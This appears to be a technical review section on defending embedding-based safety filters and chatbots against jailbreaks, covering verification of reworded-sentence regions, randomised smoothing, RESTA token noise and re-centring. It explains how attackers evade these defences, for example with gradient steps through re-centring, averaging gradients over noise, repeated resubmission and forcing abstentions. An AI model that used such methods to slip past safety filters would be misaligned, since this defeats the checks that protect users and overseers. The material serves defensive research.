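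The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of training. For the network trained with PGD in Polyjuice boxes, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, verified 88.4% of the medical boxes. Marabou verified 82.2% of the same boxes, ERAN 57.4%, and CORA, another incomplete verifier, 29.1%. At least 31% of the boxes were therefore safe but not verified by ERAN. When CORA used zonotopes around the rewordings instead of boxes, it verified 55.7%.

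A benchmark for this problem, safeNLP, was built with ANTONIO and joined an annual verification competition in 2024. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it uses boxes in a 30-dimensional Sentence-BERT space, each enclosing all the rewordings of one positive sentence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark was still in use in 2026, when α,β-CROWN ranked first overall among 13 tools.

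### When the region contains the wrong sentences

A verifier can prove that a classifier gives the same label to every point in a box, but it can't check whether that label is right for every sentence whose embedding falls there. If a box for questions about identity contains the embedding of an unrelated question, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify that question. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error.

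Automatic rewordings can change a sentence's meaning. Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. Two people checked 290 rewordings. Depending on the dataset and the person, they judged that 70% to 88% of Vicuna's versions kept the right label, compared with 85% to 98% of the simple character and word edits. They often disagreed about which rewordings had kept it.

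Casadio and colleagues then drew new boxes around all three types of rewording and again trained classifiers with PGD inside them. Marabou verified 15.9% of the robot boxes and 70.6% of the medical ones. When they discarded rewordings whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original sentence's, the shares rose to 21.9% and 73.5%. The filter improves the boxes only if the encoder places sentences with different meanings far apart.

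Casadio and colleagues looked for embedding errors by checking whether rewordings of negative sentences fell inside verified boxes. They found none for the medical queries. In the worst case for the robot questions, 3 boxes contained 101 of the 40,270 negative rewordings. They reported an error rate of 0.09% by dividing those 3 boxes by all 3,400, but the rate is 0.4% among the roughly 740 boxes that Marabou verified. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?"

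The rate is low, but it is only a lower limit, because a box may contain negative sentences that nobody tested. An error in a region verified as harmful causes a false alarm, but an error in a region verified as harmless lets a harmful message through, so Casadio and colleagues verify only the class that a filter should catch.

Training a classifier to treat whole boxes as positive also causes false alarms outside them. On reworded robot questions, training inside the boxes raised the share of positive sentences the classifier caught from 72% to 95%, but lowered the share of its positive answers that were correct from 95% to 81%. With a larger, 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, the share of correct positive answers fell from 97% to 60% on ordinary test sentences.

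### Boxes around toxic text

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied similar boxes to toxicity classifiers they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They verified only the last step of each model, a logistic regression on the vector that summarises the text, so they could find the worst corner of a rotated box exactly with the formula for z_min. They drew either one box around all 10,000 harmful texts they used from ToxiGen or one box around each cluster of those texts.

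Every configuration failed, for all three models and at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. They describe these failures as safety holes, but they can't recover a text from any of the failing vectors, and such a text may not exist.

A large box will almost certainly fail this test. Suppose 768 coordinates vary independently and affect the logit equally. Among 10,000 texts, a coordinate's most extreme value is typically almost four standard deviations from its average. The worst corner combines 768 such extremes, so its logit is about 4 × √768, or more than 100, standard deviations below that of an average harmful text. A classifier could therefore fail at that corner even if it caught every harmful text ever written.

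The boxes can also miss real harmful texts. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the 100 harmful texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back, but Llama's contained only 23%. They attribute the difference to Llama's more scattered representation of harm, but the number of coordinates probably explains part of it. In any given coordinate, a new text has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, a box with GPT-2's 768 coordinates would contain 86% of new texts, and one with Llama's 4,096 would contain 44%.

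Kezins and colleagues also modelled the harmful vectors as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds and calculated how much of each cloud scores above the threshold. They report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT at the threshold that best balances missed texts and false alarms. This method avoids the impossible corners, but it only estimates how the classifier handles typical harmful texts, and an attacker may choose one that isn't typical.

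### What a certificate covers

A certificate from this method applies to one set of classifier weights and one region. It covers every rewording whose embedding lies in that region, including ones nobody has thought of. But an attacker who can submit text can choose a rewording whose embedding lies outside the region, and a customer who submits vectors can choose such a vector directly.

It is hard to tell how many new rewordings the verified boxes would cover. Casadio and colleagues report that the verified boxes for their best classifiers contained 70.6% of the medical rewordings and 21.7% of the robot ones, but the definitions and counts suggest that these were the same rewordings they had used to draw the boxes. In that case, each rewording would fall inside its own box unless the similarity filter had removed it, and the percentages would mostly reflect the share of boxes that Marabou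 verified. A fairer test would use rewordings by people who had not seen the boxes.

An operator could get the same guarantee without a verifier by blocking every text whose embedding falls inside one of the boxes. With 3,400 boxes and 30 coordinates, this takes at most about 200,000 comparisons per message, which a computer can do almost instantly. The proof can show that a trained network already behaves this way, but the protection depends on whether the boxes contain the right sentences.

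The proof does not cover the encoder. After an encoder update, the same rewordings may fall outside the verified boxes, so the operator would need to redraw the boxes and repeat the verification.

Rounding errors can also matter, because many verifiers use exact arithmetic while a deployed classifier rounds its numbers. A result very close to the boundary can therefore depend on the software and hardware. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2026 competition accepted a counterexample as full proof of a failure only if it met the original conditions exactly in a fixed reference system. If the counterexample's output missed those conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result couldn't overrule another tool's proof. An operator can allow for rounding by verifying that the logit stays above the threshold by a small margin.

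## Does adding noise to embeddings, or re-centring them, stop the attack?

Adding noise to a sentence embedding does not protect a linear classifier if the filter takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, because the vote always matches the classifier's original decision. Noise can help a classifier with a curved boundary, but it provably protects only against small perturbations. Re-centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, undid much of the damage from one text-only attack, but an attacker can still compute a useful gradient through it.

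### Classifying one noisy copy

The cheapest defence of this kind adds noise once. For each message, the filter draws a vector η, whose coordinates are separate Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation σ, and classifies x + η instead of x. With a linear classifier, the noise changes the logit by w·η, which has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. If the threshold is zero, the probability that the filter blocks a text with logit z is

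Φ(z / (σ‖w‖₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the four-coordinate example, text A has a logit of 0.5 and w has length 2.35. With noise of σ = 0.1, the filter blocks text A 98% of the time. A signed step of 0.2 lowers the logit to −0.3, and the filter then blocks the text only 10% of the time. The noise gives the filter a small chance of catching the perturbed embedding, but it also lets the original text through about once in 60 attempts. Someone who resubmits the same message has an even chance of getting it through within 42 attempts, without using a gradient.

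Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved a limit that holds for any classifier with Gaussian noise on its input. A perturbation of length r can change the probability of a given answer by at most

2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1

For a signed step of 0.01 in 768 coordinates, r is 0.28. With σ at 0.1, the limit is 83 percentage points, which is almost no protection. Lowering the limit to 10 points would require a σ of about 1.1, which would make the noise about 30 times as long as the embedding. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report accuracy above 82% on ordinary images and guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of length 0.5.

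### What a majority vote guarantees

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the same input and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that answer. If there are two classes and the classifier gives the majority answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, the answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

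R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what the operator has measured. Suppose the filter blocks a share p of the noisy copies around x. Moving x by δ moves the whole cloud of copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that block a share p of the old cloud, the one that blocks the least of the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It blocks a share of

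Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

This probability exceeds one half when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier consistent with the measurement does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the classifier's structure and applies even to a random forest.

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.128, so the guarantee covers any rewording whose embedding lies within about 7° of the original's. The largest signed step it covers is ε = R/√d, and *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the same conversion. For 768 coordinates, ε is only 0.0046.

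The noise vector has to be much longer than the perturbations it covers. The table is for an embedding of length 1 with 768 coordinates and p = 0.9.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Typical turn from the noise | Radius R | Largest signed step covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 15° | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 54° | 0.064 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 70° | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | 80° | 0.256 | 0.0092 |

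In each row, the length of the noise vector is about 22 times R. Increasing σ extends the guarantee only if the classifier still gives the right answer on 90% of the copies, which gets harder as the noise obscures the text. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, noise of 0.1 per coordinate was enough to ruin document search.

Images are a more favourable case. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that was 67% accurate on ordinary images, and guaranteed the right answer for 49% of images against any perturbation shorter than 0.5. They point out that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before it becomes unrecognisable, so σ can grow with the number of pixels. Sentence embeddings of length 1 don't have this advantage, because their length stays the same however many coordinates they have.

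Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem either. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a wide class of distributions that draw each coordinate's noise independently, the largest signed step that smoothing can guarantee protection against shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the limit shrinks much faster, as 1/d.

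### How many copies the vote needs

The operator can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, accepting a 0.1% risk that the stated radius was wrong. Even if all n copies agree, the largest radius one can claim at that level of risk is

σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

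This gives 1.5σ for 100 copies, 2.5σ for 1,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. If σ is 0.1, covering a signed step of 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies, and the filter has to block all of them.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, because every noisy copy had to pass through a large network. A filter that adds noise to the sentence embedding runs its encoder only once, and a small classifier can score thousands of noisy copies in very little time. If the filter adds noise to the token embeddings instead, the encoder has to process every copy. Ahmed and colleagues list 35 milliseconds for one embedding, so 100 copies would take 3.5 seconds if run one after another.

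An operator who needs only an answer, not a certified radius, can use far fewer noisy copies. The procedure in Cohen and colleagues then abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate by altering an input until the vote is nearly even, so a safety filter that lets a message through whenever it abstains would be easier to evade than the guarantee suggests. Blocking the message or sending it to a check that uses more compute avoids this problem but causes more delays and false alarms.

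### Why voting doesn't change a linear classifier

Cohen and colleagues also prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives back the same classifier for every σ. The filter blocks each noisy copy with probability Φ(z / (σ‖w‖₂)), which is greater than one half exactly when z is positive. The majority of copies is therefore blocked exactly when the original classifier would block the text. If the threshold isn't zero, the same argument applies to the difference between z and the threshold.

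The guarantee doesn't add anything either. Putting p = Φ(z / (σ‖w‖₂)) into the formula for R gives

R = σ · z / (σ‖w‖₂) = z / ‖w‖₂

The noise level cancels out of R, leaving the straight-line distance from the embedding to the boundary, which anyone with the weights can calculate without noise. For text A, the filter blocks 98% of the noisy copies with σ = 0.1 and 58% with σ = 1, but R is 0.213 in both cases. The signed step of 0.2 has a length of 0.4 and changes the majority decision, just as it changed the original one.

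Averaging the noisy copies' probabilities instead of counting votes doesn't change the ROC-AUC either. The noise in the logit has the same distribution for every text, so a text with a higher original logit also has a higher average score, and the texts stay in the same order. At most, averaging changes where the threshold falls.

An operator might also block a message when only a minority of copies look harmful. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, use a small threshold τ of this kind for a filter that checks images and text together. For Gaussian noise alone, the radius becomes

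σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 0.256, twice that of a simple majority. But for a linear classifier, blocking at τ = 0.1 is the same as lowering the logit threshold by 1.28σ‖w‖₂, or 0.30 in the four-coordinate example. The operator could lower the threshold directly instead, and either change would make the filter block more harmless messages too.

Rescaling the noisy copies to length 1 can accidentally shift the threshold. With σ = 0.1 and 768 coordinates, a noisy copy has a length of about 2.9, so rescaling divides w·x by about 2.9 but leaves the constant b unchanged. If b is negative, some harmful texts that the classifier blocked will now pass. The ranking of the texts hardly changes, because every copy has nearly the same length.

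### Where voting can help

A majority vote over noisy copies can close small gaps in a curved classifier. In the one-coordinate example used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD, the filter wrongly let a harmful text through when t, the distance the coordinate had moved, was between about 0.052 and 0.108. Suppose the filter instead adds noise with σ = 0.1 to this coordinate and takes a vote. At t = 0.08, the middle of the gap, only 22% of the copies fall inside it. The classifier blocks the rest, so the vote blocks the text. At every other value of t, even fewer copies fall inside the gap, so the smoothed filter blocks the text everywhere.

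The guarantee greatly understates this success. At t = 0, the filter blocks 84% of the copies, so the formula gives R = 0.098, but no movement of any length would change the vote. Cohen and colleagues prove that the formula can understate the true radius by any amount. This is because it must hold even for the worst classifier with the same p, and many real classifiers are more robust.

Measurement is needed to tell whether a neural network or random forest on sentence embeddings has narrow gaps of this kind or a large vulnerable region. Noise won't help if an entire region of harmful texts lies on the wrong side of the boundary, because most noisy copies of those texts would also be classified as harmless. This seems to be the case for the reworded prompts that Reflex-Guard missed.

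### Training with noise

A developer can also add noise during training. Cohen and colleagues do this before smoothing, because a classifier trained only on clean inputs may misclassify noisy ones. Unlike a vote, training with noise changes a linear classifier's weights, so it can make logistic regression more robust.

This is because noise hides the difference between harmful and harmless texts in coordinates where that difference is small. Suppose a classifier uses two independent coordinates, and the two groups differ on average by 0.04 in the first and 0.004 in the second. In each coordinate, the standard deviation within each group equals the difference between the group averages, so both coordinates are equally informative. Ordinary training gives them weights of 25 and 250, and a signed step of 0.0036 in each coordinate moves the average harmful text to the boundary.

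If the developer adds noise with σ = 0.04 to the training embeddings, the weights become about 12.5 and 2.5. The classifier then relies mainly on the coordinate with the larger difference, and the average harmful text can withstand a step of 0.017, almost five times as large as before. But accuracy on ordinary texts falls from 76% to 69%, because the classifier gives little weight to useful evidence in the second coordinate.

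Adversarial training makes a similar trade, but it aims at the perturbation that does the most damage instead of a random one.

### Noise in a chatbot's token embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a defence that adds noise to token embeddings to protect the language model that writes a chatbot's answers. RESTA relies on the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than on a safety classifier, and tries to disrupt jailbreaks that suppress this tendency.

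RESTA makes ten noisy copies of the token embeddings in the user's message and adds no noise to the operator's instructions. The model predicts the next token for each copy, and the most common prediction becomes the next token of the answer. All ten copies then continue from that token. After 20 tokens, the model generates the rest of the answer from the original embeddings. Hase and colleagues chose this shortcut because an answer that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

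They compared four types of noise:

- Isotropic noise adds a separate Gaussian number to every coordinate.
- Hard directional noise makes a token's vector longer or shorter along its own direction.
- Soft directional noise adds more noise to the coordinates in which the token's vector is large.
- Orthogonal noise moves the vector only at right angles to its own direction.

Isotropic noise reduced the success of GCG suffixes on Vicuna from near its original level to zero as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Hard directional noise did the same as σ rose from 0.2 to 1.2. These ranges are closer than they look because the σ of isotropic noise applies to each of the 5,120 coordinates in a Vicuna token embedding, which gives the noise a total length of about 0.7 to 2.9, while the σ of hard directional noise is already a length.

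The table gives the main results. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe answer. AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted share of ordinary prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a stored reference answer. IFEval is the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction. PAIR uses a second language model to write persuasive rewordings of the harmful prompts, and the random-search attack combines a hand-written template with a search for effective additions.

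| Model and attack | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna, GCG | Hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Vicuna, GCG | Hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | Hard noise, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | Hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
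| Vicuna, random search | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Vicuna, random search | Soft noise, σ = 1.5 | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Llama 2, random search | None | 69% | 51% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2, random search | Orthogonal noise, σ = 0.05 | 0% | 48.9% | 36.8% |

RESTA usually preserved more usefulness than SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that changes characters in the text. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to 7%, but it also lowered the AlpacaEval score to 27.8%. RESTA still reduces usefulness, by an amount that depends on the measure. With hard noise of 0.8, the AlpacaEval score barely falls, but Vicuna loses a third of its ability to follow exact instructions.

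The table also makes RESTA look better than it would be in use, because Hase and colleagues picked the noise type separately for different attacks, while an operator has to choose one before knowing which attack will come. RESTA is also weaker against attacks that use fluent text, such as PAIR, which still succeeded 30% of the time at the strongest noise listed. GCG prompts are easier to stop. A filter that rejects improbable text caught all of them while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless prompts.

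The largest limitation is that Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on stored attack prompts from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. These prompts had been optimised against models without RESTA. An attacker who knew about the defence could average gradients over the noise, or keep searching until a prompt worked on most of the noisy copies. The results therefore show that noise disrupts existing jailbreaks, but not that it stops attackers who adapt to it.

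The judging may also favour the defence. A language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe without seeing the request, so an answer that the noise had made incoherent would probably count as a successful defence.

A safety filter could do the same by adding noise to the token embeddings, encoding and classifying each noisy copy, and taking a vote. The result for linear classifiers wouldn't apply, because the encoder between the noise and the classifier is nonlinear. We can't predict from RESTA's results how well this would work, because a classifier makes only one decision and has no refusal behaviour to rely on.

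### Noise in the words themselves

Several recent methods change words at random instead of adding noise to vectors. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words, replaces them with similar ones and takes the classifier's most common prediction. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant for text safety in which a denoising model repairs the altered text before it reaches the classifier.

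Randomly masking words can guarantee that replacing one word won't change a filter's decision. Suppose a filter makes many copies of a message, hides each word with probability 0.7 in every copy, and decides by majority vote whether to block the message. It classifies 85% of the copies as harmful. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement is visible in only 30% of the copies, so at least 55% will still be classified as harmful and the message will still be blocked. Replacing two words could affect 51% of the copies, so a harmful majority is no longer guaranteed.

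These guarantees are measured in changed words, so they apply directly to people who can submit only text, and they avoid the embedding gap. They can also strengthen a filter whose final classifier is linear, because the encoder processes every altered copy. However, a thorough rewording changes far more words than these guarantees usually cover, and hiding most of a message's words may remove its meaning.

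Delattre and colleagues add Gaussian noise to an image and randomly change its caption. They test the method on memes whose image and caption are each harmless alone but hateful together. They derive a joint guarantee for the image and caption, because an attacker could stay within the limits of two separate guarantees and still change the combined decision. A competing method that keeps only random parts of the image and caption couldn't certify any of these memes, probably because the harm disappears when either is incomplete.

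### What re-centring does

Many encoders place all their embeddings on one side of the space. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.71 between unrelated Wikipedia entries for the encoder sentence-t5-base. If the embeddings have length 1, their average, μ, has a length of about 0.84. Every embedding therefore contains a large component that carries no information about its particular text.

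Re-centring subtracts this average and rescales the result to length 1:

x′ = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖₂

The paper tested re-centring on the three kinds of safety classifier that its text-only attack had reduced to near-chance performance. These were logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, each trained to detect harmful prompts or harmful answers. Re-centring restored much of the lost ROC-AUC, and in some cases nearly all of it. It also raised all three classifiers' ROC-AUC on ordinary texts.

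For logistic regression, the subtraction alone can't explain the improvement, because

w·(x − μ) + b = w·x + (b − w·μ)

Subtracting the average embedding only changes the classifier's constant term, which training adjusts anyway. Any real effect must come from the rescaling, which divides each text's centred embedding by its distance from the average.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found the same pattern in accuracy on ordinary texts. Across five encoders, subtracting the average without rescaling changed the mean score on a large set of tasks by no more than 0.15 percentage points, while subtracting it with rescaling raised the score by 0.03 to 0.59 points. This isn't independent confirmation, because Sun and Liang also worked on the earlier paper. The comparison also didn't measure resistance to attacks.

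Ren and colleagues recommend a slightly different correction, which removes each embedding's component along the average direction before rescaling. In classification tasks, it clearly improved 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed none. But after seeing early results, they had favoured encoders with a large average embedding, so most of those tested had one. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect, so the average direction seems to matter.

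Stronger corrections can make performance worse. Whitening, which gives the embeddings the same spread in every direction, lowered the scores of all five encoders, one of them by 5.2 points. Standardising each coordinate did little to protect the safety classifiers in the earlier paper and sometimes lowered their ROC-AUC. This may be partly because it magnifies directions in which ordinary texts hardly vary.

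### Why a gradient still gets through

Re-centring is a fixed calculation with no sudden jumps, so an attacker can include it when computing the gradient. If r is the distance ‖x − μ‖₂, the gradient of the logit with respect to the original embedding is

(w − (w·x′)x′) / r

This is the same formula as for ordinary rescaling, divided by r. When the encoder is public, anyone can also estimate the average μ from a collection of texts, and the earlier paper found that a little over 100 texts were enough.

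For a linear classifier with b = 0 and a threshold of zero, dividing by r can't change the sign of the logit, so the filter blocks a text exactly when w·(x − μ) is positive. The boundary is therefore flat in the original space, and a signed step lowers w·(x − μ) by ε‖w‖₁. Suppose μ is (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1) in the four-coordinate example. Text A then has w·(x − μ) = 1.1, and a signed step of 0.3 lowers this to −0.1, so the filter lets the embedding through. If b isn't zero, the boundary curves and an attacker may need several steps, which PGD can take.

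Re-centring also enlarges perturbations relative to the embedding. If the average embedding μ has length 0.84, a typical embedding lies about 0.54 from it, so rescaling nearly doubles any small movement. A signed step of 0.01 in each of 768 coordinates could turn the original embedding by 16° and the re-centred one by up to 31°. The angles between texts grow as well, so the classifier isn't necessarily weaker, but a perturbation budget measured before re-centring isn't comparable with one measured after it.

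Removing the average direction entirely blocks any shift along it. An attacker can still shift the embedding along the other 767 directions, and the gradient points only along those because the classifier no longer responds to the removed one.

Fixed random projections have the same weakness. If P is a matrix that mixes the coordinates or reduces their number, a linear classifier with weights v computes v·(Px), which equals (Pᵀv)·x. This is a linear classifier on the original embedding with weights Pᵀv, so an attacker can compute the signed step from those weights. Drawing a new projection for every message adds randomness, but an attacker can average gradients over the draws.

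*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* tested re-centring against additions found for the original embeddings. A stricter test would search for new additions with re-centring in place. If customers can submit vectors, it would also run PGD through the whole calculation, including the re-centring.

Re-centring is better suited to accidental changes. If an encoder update shifts every embedding by the same vector, their average shifts by that vector too, and subtracting the new average removes the shift. This would fix the misplaced threshold that such drift can cause, and the operator would need only a sample of unlabelled text to estimate the new average.
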